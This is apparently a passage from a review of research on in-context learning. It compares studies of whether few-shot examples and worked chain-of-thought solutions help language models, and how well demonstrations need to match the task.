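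*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) gives a model one example, such as Germany with the label Berlin, and checks whether the label brings up the word for the task, "capital". It did on some datasets but not on others. A more direct method, described in *Beyond Prediction* (2026), is to ask the model to write down the instruction behind a set of examples and then test that instruction on new questions. Neither method has yet shown whether stronger models gain little from examples because they had already identified the task before seeing them.

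The account predicts large losses only if the examples also point to a wrong task. If the model learned the intended task in training, correct and representative examples favour that task on average over every alternative. An ideal reasoner could still do worse because of an unlucky draw or unusual examples, but it generally would not. Yet Qwen3 235B did much worse on the court decisions when given correctly labelled examples, even when they roughly matched the natural mix of outcomes. The account can describe that loss as a shift towards a wrong task, but it does not explain why the shift happened. A real model can also depart from the ideal one, and Tong and colleagues include a separate error term for this in their formulas.

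Two models that have learned their training text about equally well can still gain different amounts from examples in the prompt. Xie and colleagues trained an older type of network with 28 million parameters and a transformer, the usual design for language models, with 115 million on artificial text. The two predicted new text of the same kind about equally well, but given 64 examples, the older network reached 95.8% accuracy and the transformer 84.7%.

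Marinescu and colleagues found differences of this kind in real models. When the class names gave a zero-shot accuracy of 40% to 60%, examples added 15 to 25 points, and accuracy rose faster in the 70B model than in the smaller ones. When the class names were nearly meaningless, accuracy often stayed close to chance even after 40 examples. A constant factor of 3 per example would have outweighed any reasonable prior long before then, so those examples must have given the model almost no usable evidence.

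The prediction can reverse if the stronger model learns more from each example. Suppose that the stronger model has a prior of 0.5 and multiplies the odds by 9 for each example, while the weaker one keeps its prior of 0.1 and its factor of 3. After two examples the stronger model reaches 0.988, a rise of 49 points against the weaker model's 40. Small gains for strong models therefore depend on a high prior as well as on how much each model learns from an example. On an unfamiliar task, a strong model may learn more from each example without having a high prior.

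## Do worked solutions help models that already reason step by step?

In 2022, Google researchers found that worked solutions made large models much better at mathematics. The solutions raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

Newer models gain much less from chain-of-thought prompts. *chain-of-thought in large language models*, a blog post by bythyag, reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 94.81% on GSM8K with a baseline prompt and 94.88% with a chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-4.1 already solves nearly all of GSM8K, so this comparison cannot show whether worked solutions have stopped helping. Harder problems and weaker models would give a better test.

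### Models without special reasoning training

Cheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They used the whole GSM8K test set and 5,000 problems from MATH, and in every prompt they told the model to reason step by step and box its answer.

On GSM8K, worked solutions first seemed to help because of how the replies were scored. Common evaluation programs take the last number in a reply as the answer, but a model given no examples usually puts its answer in a box, as instructed, and may write other numbers after it. In one reply the boxed answer was 6, which was correct, but the program took 12 as the answer. Under this scoring, prompts with eight worked solutions consistently beat prompts with none (zero-shot). When the team used the boxed number instead, zero-shot prompting did better. That first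 comparison was biased towards zero-shot because they corrected only the zero-shot scores, but in the later experiments they corrected the scores for every prompt.

To find better examples, they then tried seven ways of choosing eight solutions from the training problems. One chose at random, another chose by similarity to the question, and others favoured solutions with many steps or sets that were both varied and relevant. For most models, on both tests, accuracy was about the same as with no examples, or worse. Changing the number of examples for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B did not help much either. Four or six many-step solutions beat zero-shot on GSM8K by about 0.2 points, which is two or three problems. On MATH, nearly every prompt with examples scored below zero-shot.

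On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 mistakes without examples and 182 with eight, but it missed only 91 questions both times. The examples corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91. With that many changes, the standard error of the gain is about one percentage point, so the test can't reliably detect a true gain or loss of that size. Choosing the better of the two prompts for each question would raise accuracy from 86% to at most 93%.

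Some weaker models still gained from examples after the scoring was corrected, including Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Qwen-7B. But Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best with no examples. Both are small models that still get many competition problems wrong, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain this. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need to see it in the prompt. In terms of the Bayesian account, these models would already have a high prior on the method of solution. The difference between old and new models fits this idea but does not establish it, because the models also differ in size, developer and instruction tuning.

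### What happens when the solutions are nonsense?

If a model learns reasoning from a worked solution, spoiling the reasoning should lower its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they blanked out parts of the examples under the old GSM8K scoring. They replaced the questions with "xxx", then the working as well, and finally everything, including the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage and reached the zero-shot level once everything was blank. They concluded that the examples mainly taught the format. But the old scoring penalized both bad format and bad arithmetic, so this experiment alone cannot rule out that some of the loss came from the missing working.

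The second experiment tested the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The worked solutions came from the datasets, from Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same developer, or from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The team replaced half or all of the words in each solution with "XXX", or shuffled the words. In most cases accuracy hardly changed, so these models were about as accurate with eight blocks of "XXX" as with eight solutions by a strong model.

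Even when left intact, worked solutions from stronger models rarely improved on zero-shot prompting, though six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5 72B above its zero-shot score on MATH. The models also did not start checking and revising their own work as R1 does.

Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 7B gave little attention to the examples while it wrote its answer. This is weaker evidence than the result with nonsense solutions, because information from the examples can still reach the answer through the question's tokens, as in Ovcharov's attention experiment.

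None of these models had been trained with the reinforcement learning that produces long reasoning. A reasoning model might use a worked solution better than they do, because it can compare the solution with the new problem before it answers, or worse, because a short solution leads it to reason less.

### Reasoning models given another model's reasoning

According to *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek found R1 sensitive to its prompt, warned in 2025 that the usual worked solutions might lower its scores, and tested it without them. The paper also reports that OpenAI's guide for its o-series reasoning models, as of August 2025, recommended against chain-of-thought prompts. That advice concerns asking for step-by-step reasoning and does not by itself rule out examples.

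One possible reason for such losses is that the standard examples date from a time of weaker models and are worse than what a reasoning model would write itself. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using solutions that R1 had written, including its long reasoning. For each question, they retrieved the solutions to the most similar questions from a collection of 114,000. They gave these to three small Qwen3 models and to two models distilled from R1, which had 7 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had trained the distilled models on R1's output, so the examples matched the text they had learned to reason from.

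Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests, and it fell further with each added worked solution. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong school students, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one lowered it by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8.

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A loss of 6 to 16 points is two to five problems, and a loss of 35 is ten or eleven. Wang and colleagues averaged over five runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in the replies but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. Every model lost points on both tests, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

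The length of the examples may explain part of the loss. For AIME, an R1 solution averaged about 6,100 tokens of reasoning and 750 of final answer, so three take up nearly 21,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues capped the context at 32,000 tokens. If that cap covered both the prompt and the reply, a model given three examples had only about 11,000 tokens left for its own reasoning, and hard contest problems often take more. The GPQA examples were about half as long and caused a smaller loss. Counting the replies that hit the limit would show how much of the 35-point loss this explains.

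### Copying and failing to transfer

After reading the models' replies, Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think the models fail because they either copy from an example that only looks similar or miss a method that would have carried over.

Wang and colleagues illustrate copying with an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example used the same digits, but the task was to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups. The model borrowed the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This conclusion is right, though Wang and colleagues count it as the error. The digits add up to 36, and a number is divisible by 11 only if its two sums differ by a multiple of 11. Two sums that total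 36 differ by an even amount, so the difference is 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would make the smaller sum 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Any error in the reply must be elsewhere, perhaps in ignoring that the last digit must be even.

Their chemistry case is more convincing. The example and the question both asked the model to rank compounds, but by different properties. The model carried over the idea of a simple ranking rule and sorted the groups attached to a benzene ring into two classes, overlooking the halogens, a well-known exception.

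In two problems, the model failed to apply the method shown in the worked example. In the first, people had to be seated in 16 chairs so that nobody had a neighbour on both sides. The example handled a different seating rule by listing every forbidden pair of neighbours. The model could have used the same method to list the forbidden runs of three chairs, but it applied a stricter rule that no two people could sit together. In the second, a physics problem, the example computed a particle's lifetime at rest, lengthened it to allow for the particle's speed, and multiplied by the speed to find how far the particle travelled. The model skipped the middle step and got too short a distance.

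These are individual replies, and Wang and colleagues do not say how often each failure occurred. Showing that the examples caused the errors would also require the same models' replies to the same problems without examples.

### Removing the example before the answer

To locate the harm, Wang and colleagues split a reply into reasoning and answer:

```
P(reasoning, answer | question, examples)
    = P(reasoning | question, examples)
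      × P(answer | question, reasoning, examples)
```

The examples affect both factors. Two-step inference removes them from the second by having the model write its reasoning with the example in the prompt, then answer from a new prompt that contains only the question and that reasoning. This beat ordinary one-shot prompting on both tests but did not reach the zero-shot scores, so some of the damage happens while the model reasons.

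Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, also keeps the example's solution out of the reasoning stage. The model first writes a comparison of the two questions, then uses it to pick out strategies from the example that might carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem with those notes and without the example's solution. An extended version, Insight-to-Solve+, adds up to three rounds of criticising and revising the reasoning.

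The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three open models in this test. Voting means that the model answers the question several times with no examples, and the most common answer counts as its final answer.

| Test and model | Zero-shot | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | Insight-to-Solve+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
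| AIME 2025, R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 7B | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 14B | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| GPQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

Insight-to-Solve beats zero-shot in every row, but it also lets the model work on the question more than once. It beats a vote of three, which involves a similar number of passes over the question, by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, less than one problem. The extended version does about as well as a vote of 32, which uses no examples. Its score in each row is also the best of three rounds of revision, which favors it, and Wang and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of rounds after seeing the results. Much of the gain may come from the extra computation and little from the examples.

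The method raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, by 14 points, or about four problems. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA. Two models are too few to generalise from, but as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the model with more reasoning ability from training gained less.

### The case for large gains

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion with almost the same models. They ran six mathematics tests on five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two reasoning models from other developers. Adding five short worked solutions to the prompt raised accuracy in 33 of the 42 combinations of model and test.

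Many of the increases were large. On AIME 2024, also a set of 30 problems, the 32B model solved 3 without examples, 17 with one worked solution and 13 with five. One solution did at least as well as any larger number for all four models in that comparison, but it used only 30 problems and one choice of examples, so the ranking could easily change.

The distilled 7B model in Ge and colleagues' test was probably not working properly. It scored 6.7% on AIME 2024, while the distilled 7B model in Wang and colleagues' test scored 42.0% on AIME 2025 without examples. The contests differ in difficulty from year to year, but hardly by that much. Many replies in Ge and colleagues' test contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, while others were full of self-corrections such as "Wait, let me check". On AIME, the 32B model averaged 414 self-corrections per problem and the 1.5B model averaged 838.

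The set-up is a likely cause. The zero-shot prompt was the bare question between the words "Question:" and "Answer:", with no instruction. The models also chose the single most probable token at every step, which can trap a reasoning model in a loop. With five solutions in the prompt, the 32B model's self-corrections fell from 414 per problem to fewer than three, and its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. The examples made a malfunctioning reasoning model write like an ordinary one, and correct replies on MATH clustered at about 100 tokens of reasoning, close to the length of the solutions in the prompt.

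The table gives accuracy in per cent for three prompts: the bare question, the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the question preceded by five worked solutions.

| R1-distilled model | MATH, bare | MATH, "step by step" | MATH, five solutions | AIME 2024, bare | AIME 2024, "step by step" | AIME 2024, five solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 14.4 | 37.7 | 55.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
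| 7B | 29.4 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 64.3 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| 14B | 35.3 | 61.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 33.0 |
| 32B | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

On MATH, a single phrase produced most of the improvement for the 7B and 32B models. It raised the 32B model's score from 42.3% to 75.6%, and five worked solutions added only 3.4 points more. Comparing solutions with an instruction, as Cheng and colleagues did, shrinks the gain from solutions for every model on MATH.

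The 8B model is the informative case because its zero-shot scores were the only ones on the contest problems that look normal. It was the only distilled model built on Llama instead of Qwen, and its prompts labelled the two parts as a user's message and an assistant's reply, which is closer to the format that chat models see in training. Adding examples lowered its contest scores from 11 correct AIME problems to 7, and from 62.5% to 50.0% on AMC 2023, an easier contest. It also lost 9.1 points on GSM8K, though it gained on MATH and on a set of SAT questions. So on contest problems, the result for the one model with a normal baseline agrees with that of Wang and colleagues.

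Ge and colleagues report gains as relative changes, so the 1.5B model's rise from 5.7% to 32.8% on GSM8K with the "step by step" phrase appears as 475%. They also conclude that large models benefit most on hard problems and small models on easy ones. On AIME, the 32B model gained far more than the 1.5B model, but both started near zero with a faulty prompt, so the larger model may simply have had more ability for the examples to bring out.

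### From 16 solutions to 128

Most tests of worked solutions put no more than eight in the prompt. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128, using the solutions supplied with the datasets. These included DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, and the geometry and number theory sections of MATH.

As the number of examples grew, the models without reasoning training improved steadily on classification tasks, but their mathematics scores went up and down, and Llama 3.3 70B got worse at mathematics with more solutions. Four reasoning models (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, QwQ 32B and the full R1) kept improving on mathematics. Qwen3 14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning per problem became 24% shorter. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 65.8% with 128 solutions.

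The whole gain on geometry came with the last doubling. The scores with 16, 32, 64 and 128 solutions were 66.2%, 65.8%, 65.1% and 73.1%. On DetectiveQA the model's score fell 3.2 points between 16 and 128. Chung and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model that is stronger than Qwen3 14B on all three tests. Its score stayed between 74.7% and 76.0% on geometry, showed no clear trend on number theory, and rose from 80.5% to 85.7% on DetectiveQA.

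These published accuracies start at 16 solutions and include no zero-shot score, so they don't show whether 128 solutions work better than none. The curve would rise in the same way if a model lost ten points from its first few solutions and regained seven by the 128th.

Chung and colleagues tested whether the reasoning in the solutions mattered by keeping every question and answer but replacing all the working with the working from the first example. With 16 solutions this made no real difference, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' nonsense experiment. With 128, it lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3 14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that the models absorb procedures from the examples, but the effect is small. With mismatched working, the 8B model still gained 8.1 points between 16 and 128 solutions, compared with 9.4 points with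 the proper working. The 14B model's gain fell by about half, from 6.9 points to 3.6.

The source of the solutions mattered more. A model usually did better with solutions it had written itself than with those in the dataset, even when its own were wrong. On geometry, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.6% with 16 of its own wrong solutions and 23.6% with 16 correct ones from the dataset. Chung and colleagues say that this advantage shrinks as models get stronger, because strong models can follow anyone's reasoning. But when they repeated the number theory test and averaged over five orders of the examples, the stronger model gained more from its own solutions. Qwen3 14B gained 3.0 to 4.5 points, depending on how many it saw, and Qwen3 8B gained 0.2 to 3.0.

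The order of the solutions also affected scores. In mathematics, scores varied more between orders as the number of solutions grew, whereas in classification they vary less. Chung and colleagues turned each solution into an embedding and treated the sequence as a path through those points. Orders with fewer sharp turns tended to score higher. Given the same 16 geometry solutions, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% when they were in a smooth order and 72.7% when the order was full of sharp turns. That difference of nearly eight points is as large as many of the gains and losses in dispute.

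### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in almost every part of the comparison.

| Study | Models | Worked solutions in the prompt | Baseline | Result in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, no reasoning training | Usually eight, short | Instruction to reason step by step | No gain for stronger models, gains for some weaker ones |
| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning models, 1.7B to 32B | One to three, about 7,000 tokens each on AIME, chosen by similarity | Question without examples | Losses that grow with the number of examples |
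| Ge and colleagues | Reasoning models, 1.5B to 32B | One to five, short | Bare question, no instruction | Large gains, except for the 8B model on contests |
| Chung and colleagues | Both kinds, up to the full R1 | 16 to 128, from the datasets | Fewer solutions | Gains for most reasoning models, none clear for GPT-5.2 |

Ge and colleagues' results conflict with the others mostly because of their baseline. Their models did so badly on the bare question that almost any sensible addition to the prompt would have helped, and one short phrase often helped nearly as much as five worked solutions. Their data are good evidence that examples can make up for a bad prompt, but much weaker evidence about whether examples help a model that already reasons normally.

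Wang and colleagues and Chung and colleagues both tested Qwen3 8B and found opposite trends, so the model cannot be the reason for the difference. Their examples differ greatly in length, since one R1 solution is as long as many dataset solutions. They also selected examples differently. Wang and colleagues retrieved the examples whose questions looked most like the new one, but Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks, similar examples did worse than dissimilar or random ones. In one geometry case, the retrieved solution relied on the fixed proportions of a triangle with a 60-degree angle, while the new problem was worded similarly but needed a different method. Selecting by similarity may therefore have made Wang and colleagues' losses larger than random selection would have.

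Both trends could also be part of one pattern, in which scores fall with the first few solutions and recover with dozens. Chung and colleagues have no scores for fewer than 16 solutions, and Wang and colleagues have none for more than three, so their results don't overlap. Researchers could test this by running Qwen3 8B on the same problems with 0, 1, 3, 16 and 128 short solutions, in its normal chat format and with enough room to finish its reasoning. They would need far more than 30 problems and would need to try the same examples in several orders.

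## How much does it matter that demonstrations match the task?

Wang et al. and Chung et al. both gave Qwen3 8B solved mathematics problems as examples. Adding more of them lowered the model's accuracy in one study and raised it in the other, so an example can come from the right subject and still not help.

Demonstration-task alignment is how closely the examples match the real question, and it has at least six parts. Each row of the table gives a demonstration that is a poor match in one respect for the question "If pens are three for £2, how much do twelve cost?"

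| Part of alignment | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Subject | A logic puzzle about who sits next to whom |
| Solution method | A question about how many of twelve pens remain after three go missing |
| Answer format | A price question answered "£5", when the instruction asks for a number in a box |
| Label correctness | A price question with the wrong price as its answer |
| Difficulty | A competition problem in number theory |
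| Length | A price question followed by pages of reasoning and self-correction |

Researchers find these parts hard to vary one at a time, because a harder problem usually has a longer solution, and a problem from another subject usually needs another method and another kind of answer. Label correctness is the easiest to isolate, and Min and colleagues did so by using random labels.

### Choosing examples by similarity

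To find the examples most similar to a question, a retrieval system first runs every solved example in a pool through an encoder, a model that turns a text into an embedding, and stores the results. When a question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and scores each example by cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)
```

Here q is the question's embedding, e is the example's, the dot means the same as in Cui and Sachan's formula, and |q| is the square root of q · q. The system ranks the examples by score and inserts the top few in the prompt before the question.

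According to *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025), researchers concentrated on making a few examples as relevant as possible because early models could not read long prompts. One of the first retrieval systems used RoBERTa, an older language model, as its encoder and selected the examples nearest to each question. Luo and colleagues' survey showed that retrieval worked well with GPT-3 and similar models.

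However, the most similar example may not use the right solution method. The simplest version compares word counts instead of using an encoder. Suppose the question is "What do twelve pens cost at three for £2?" and the pool holds two examples, "How many of twelve pens are left after three go missing?" and "How much is a box of thirty eggs if six eggs sell for £1?" The first shares three words with the question and scores 0.30. The second shares only "for" and scores 0.08, so the system picks the subtraction problem, although the egg problem has the right method (count the sets, then multiply by the price). A good encoder would reflect that the pens and the eggs are both for sale, but nothing in the procedure makes it compare methods.

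*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that similarity ranking also ignores what the model already knows, so the examples it picks often add little. This should matter most for strong models, which already know more.

Results are mixed in robot control, where the demonstrations are recordings of a task. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) measured how much each recording raised a robot's success rate on 19 tasks. Sets of five recordings chosen for this effect beat sets chosen for visual similarity by about 11 points, and the similar sets did no better than random ones. Choosing by similarity found recordings of the right task, but not the useful ones. In *SAIL* (2026), however, a single similar demonstration beat both a fixed one and a random one. Similarity may help more when the pool mixes many tasks than when every candidate already shows the right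 one.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* describes what happens when researchers change the examples in a prompt but keep the answers correct. In the main experiment, 15 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 32 examples in the prompt. The researchers edited some examples to reverse their sentiment and changed the labels to match. For instance, they changed "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed its label from positive to negative.

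The researchers varied the share of the 32 examples they edited from 0% to 100%. At 0%, the prompt still contains all 32 examples in their original wording. The researchers did not edit the test sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of the models, averaged over 100 random runs.

| Model | No examples | 0% edited | 50% edited | 100% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
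| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

When half of the examples were edited, none of the 15 models lost more than 5 points compared with the original examples. The large losses came when few or no original examples remained, mostly in small models. The researchers think these models mistook the reversal for part of the rule and applied it to ordinary sentences.

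In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the example sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." With all 32 replaced, Llama 3.1 8B still scored 95.1% and Llama 2 7B scored 85.6%, so irrelevant sentences did less damage than relevant, correctly labelled ones that all shared a misleading pattern. Similarity retrieval could not have filtered out the harmful examples, because the edits barely changed the sentences. The average cosine similarity between a sentence and its edited version was 0.92.

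Zero-shot accuracy is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses when the examples are edited. Gemma 4 2B and Gemma 4 31B both labelled every sentence correctly without examples, but when all the examples were edited, the 2B model lost 17 points and the 31B model lost almost nothing. Qwen2.5 3B had the lowest zero-shot score and stayed above it throughout. Size is a better predictor, although Llama 2 70B lost more than Llama 2 13B. The test was also too easy to show much benefit from good examples, because several models already labelled every sentence correctly without any. It probably had about 110 sentences, since the zero-shot scores move in steps of 0.9 points.

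The researchers then edited the test sentences too, so that the edited examples matched the questions and the original ones did not. Eleven of the 15 models did better with edited examples than with original ones. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5 32B, which scored 79.1% with no examples, 37.3% with original examples and 99.2% with edited ones. So a large model can also do much worse when its examples are correct but mismatched. The two smallest models did worse with matching examples than with none. Qwen3.5 2B fell from 58.2% with no examples to 15.8%, so far below guessing that it must have been giving the opposite of the right answer most of the time.

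Two further experiments added distractions to the examples without changing the answers. In logic puzzles, the researchers inserted irrelevant facts and shuffled the rest. The paper reports the losses as relative changes, which makes the small models look more fragile than they were. On the hardest puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.2 per cent of its score and the 70B version lost 7.1 per cent, but the losses in points were 5.9 and 5.3. The main difference between the two models was how much the clean examples had helped them. Even with distractions in every example, the 70B model scored 11.4 points above its zero-shot score, while the 8B model scored 1.1 points below its own.

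In arithmetic, the distractions were irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. On the more complex problems, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% for Llama 2 7B but did not fall for the 13B and 70B versions.

The position of the edited examples also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With 28 of the 32 film examples edited, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9% when the edited ones were scattered at random and 58.1% when they came last, next to the question. The paper takes this as a sign that small models rely too much on the last examples in the prompt. But Llama 3.1 8B did worst when the edited examples came first.

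### Examples from another subject

In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more drastic mismatch. They paired questions from one set of reasoning problems with examples from another, in 25 combinations that covered logic, arithmetic and law-school admission tests. Every prompt stated the required answer format, so the models had little to learn about format from the examples. The researchers compared retrieving examples by embeddings with retrieving them by BM25, which matches words and gives more weight to rare ones.

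The table shows how many points three Gemma 3 models gained over their zero-shot accuracy on LogicalDeduction, a set of multiple-choice deduction puzzles. ProntoQA, FOLIO and ProofWriter contain other kinds of logic problems, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems.

| Source of examples | 4B, word matching | 12B, word matching | 27B, word matching | 4B, embeddings | 12B, embeddings | 27B, embeddings |
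|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | −19.7 | −9.0 | +6.3 | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| FOLIO | −19.7 | −6.7 | +9.0 | −2.3 | +4.7 | +8.3 |
| ProofWriter | −19.3 | −6.0 | +9.3 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | +4.7 | +7.0 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |

Without examples, the 27B model scored highest, at about 78%, followed by the 12B model at about 73% and the 4B model at about 60%. The 27B model also gained the most in every row. Across all 25 combinations, examples retrieved by embeddings lowered the 4B model's accuracy in 13 cases, the 12B model's in 10 and the 27B model's in 5. The 27B model's losses were all smaller than one point.

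Small differences for the 4B model mean little, because its score on these puzzles without examples varies from 56.3% to 62.7% across the results. The losses of nearly 20 points are much larger than that variation, and they depended on which examples the system picked. When the system chose examples from the same pools using embeddings instead of word matching, the 4B model scored 17 to 22 points higher on the three logic sources, while the 27B model's score changed by at most 4 points. A poor choice of examples can therefore lower a weak model's score much more than a strong model's.

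Liu and colleagues describe this as an "absorption threshold", a size above which models reliably benefit from examples from other subjects. The puzzle results look more like a gradual change with size, with the 12B model between the other two almost everywhere. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen and Llama models and found that larger models made steadier use of additional examples.

The researchers attribute the gains to shared structure between the puzzles and their examples. They took the puzzles that the 27B model solved only with examples, and had another model sort both by the shape of the reasoning, such as a single chain of deductions or two chains that join. Many of these puzzles had examples with a compatible shape. But both retrieval methods mostly returned examples of one common shape anyway, and the analysis left out the puzzles that the model still failed to solve with examples,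 so it cannot show that matching shapes caused the gains.

### Too many relevant examples

Tang and colleagues used on-topic examples and varied their number from 0 to 160. Seven models sorted software requirements into functional ones, which state what a program must do, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as security or speed. The team chose examples at random, with embeddings, or with TF-IDF, a word-matching method related to BM25. Six models did best with TF-IDF, while Llama 3.2 3B did best with random examples.

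On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, levelled off. Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. The difference between large and small models was clearer on a harder version of the task with 12 categories. The two Llama models and Gemma got much worse as examples were added, the two GPT models held roughly steady, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 examples.

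Tang and colleagues call the decline over-prompting and attribute it to the models' limited ability to use long prompts. Retrieval could also contribute, because the system inserts the most similar examples first, so each additional example tends to be less relevant than those before it. As the prompt gets longer, its examples become less relevant on average, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

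GPT-4o reached an F1 score of only 76% on the 12-category task, against 92% for DeepSeek-V3. The labels followed an old edition of an international standard for software quality, and the team suspected that GPT-4o had learned the new edition. When they relabelled the data to match the new edition, GPT-4o rose to 90.5%, the best of the seven models, and all the models reached their peak scores with fewer examples. This fits the idea that a model needs more evidence from the prompt when the labels contradict what it has already learned. However, relabelling also reduced the number of categories to nine, which makes the task easier, and the two GPT-4o scores come from different splits of the data into examples and test questions.

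### Long examples and short ones

In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found some of the largest losses from retrieved examples. They tested Mistral's Ministral 3 8B on 200 competition mathematics problems, using the model's own correct solutions to other problems as examples. The retrieved examples came from a pool of problems that the model had solved on only some attempts, so they were harder than the random ones and had longer solutions.

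| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Replies that answered an example instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5 | not applicable |
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 |
| One retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 |

Replacing three random examples with three similar, retrieved ones lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Both scores are far below the 87.5% that the model reached with no examples. With one retrieved example, the prompt was about as long as with three random ones, and accuracy was 68.5%. Prompt length therefore seems to explain most of the difference between random and retrieved examples.

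The last column shows that with three retrieved examples, 64.3% of the model's replies gave the answer to one of the examples, which accounts for almost nine-tenths of its mistakes. The model was answering the wrong problem, a cruder failure than copying an unsuitable method from a similar one. Other models of similar size were less affected. Three random examples lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 83.2% to 79.8% and raised that of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, from 67.7% to 77.9%. Gemma's gain probably came from the answer format, because its accuracy without examples rose to 91.1% when the researchers used another model to extract its answers.

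To separate the effect of prompt length from that of example quality, Zhang and colleagues reworded each problem into a near-twin with the same solution process. They discarded twins with the same final answer as the original, which left 318 pairs. Putting one short worked twin in the prompt raised accuracy well above the score with no examples. The researchers then lengthened the prompt by repeating the twin or adding unrelated examples. Accuracy rose further at first but eventually fell below the score with no examples, even when the prompt contained only copies of the twin.

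Concise, well-matched examples can therefore help a model even when long ones confuse it. But a twin of the question is about as well matched as an example can be, much like Cui and Sachan's oracle demonstrations, and a real pool of examples rarely contains one. Normal prompts also don't repeat the same example dozens of times, so accuracy may start to fall at a different point with varied examples.

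### Demonstrations for agents

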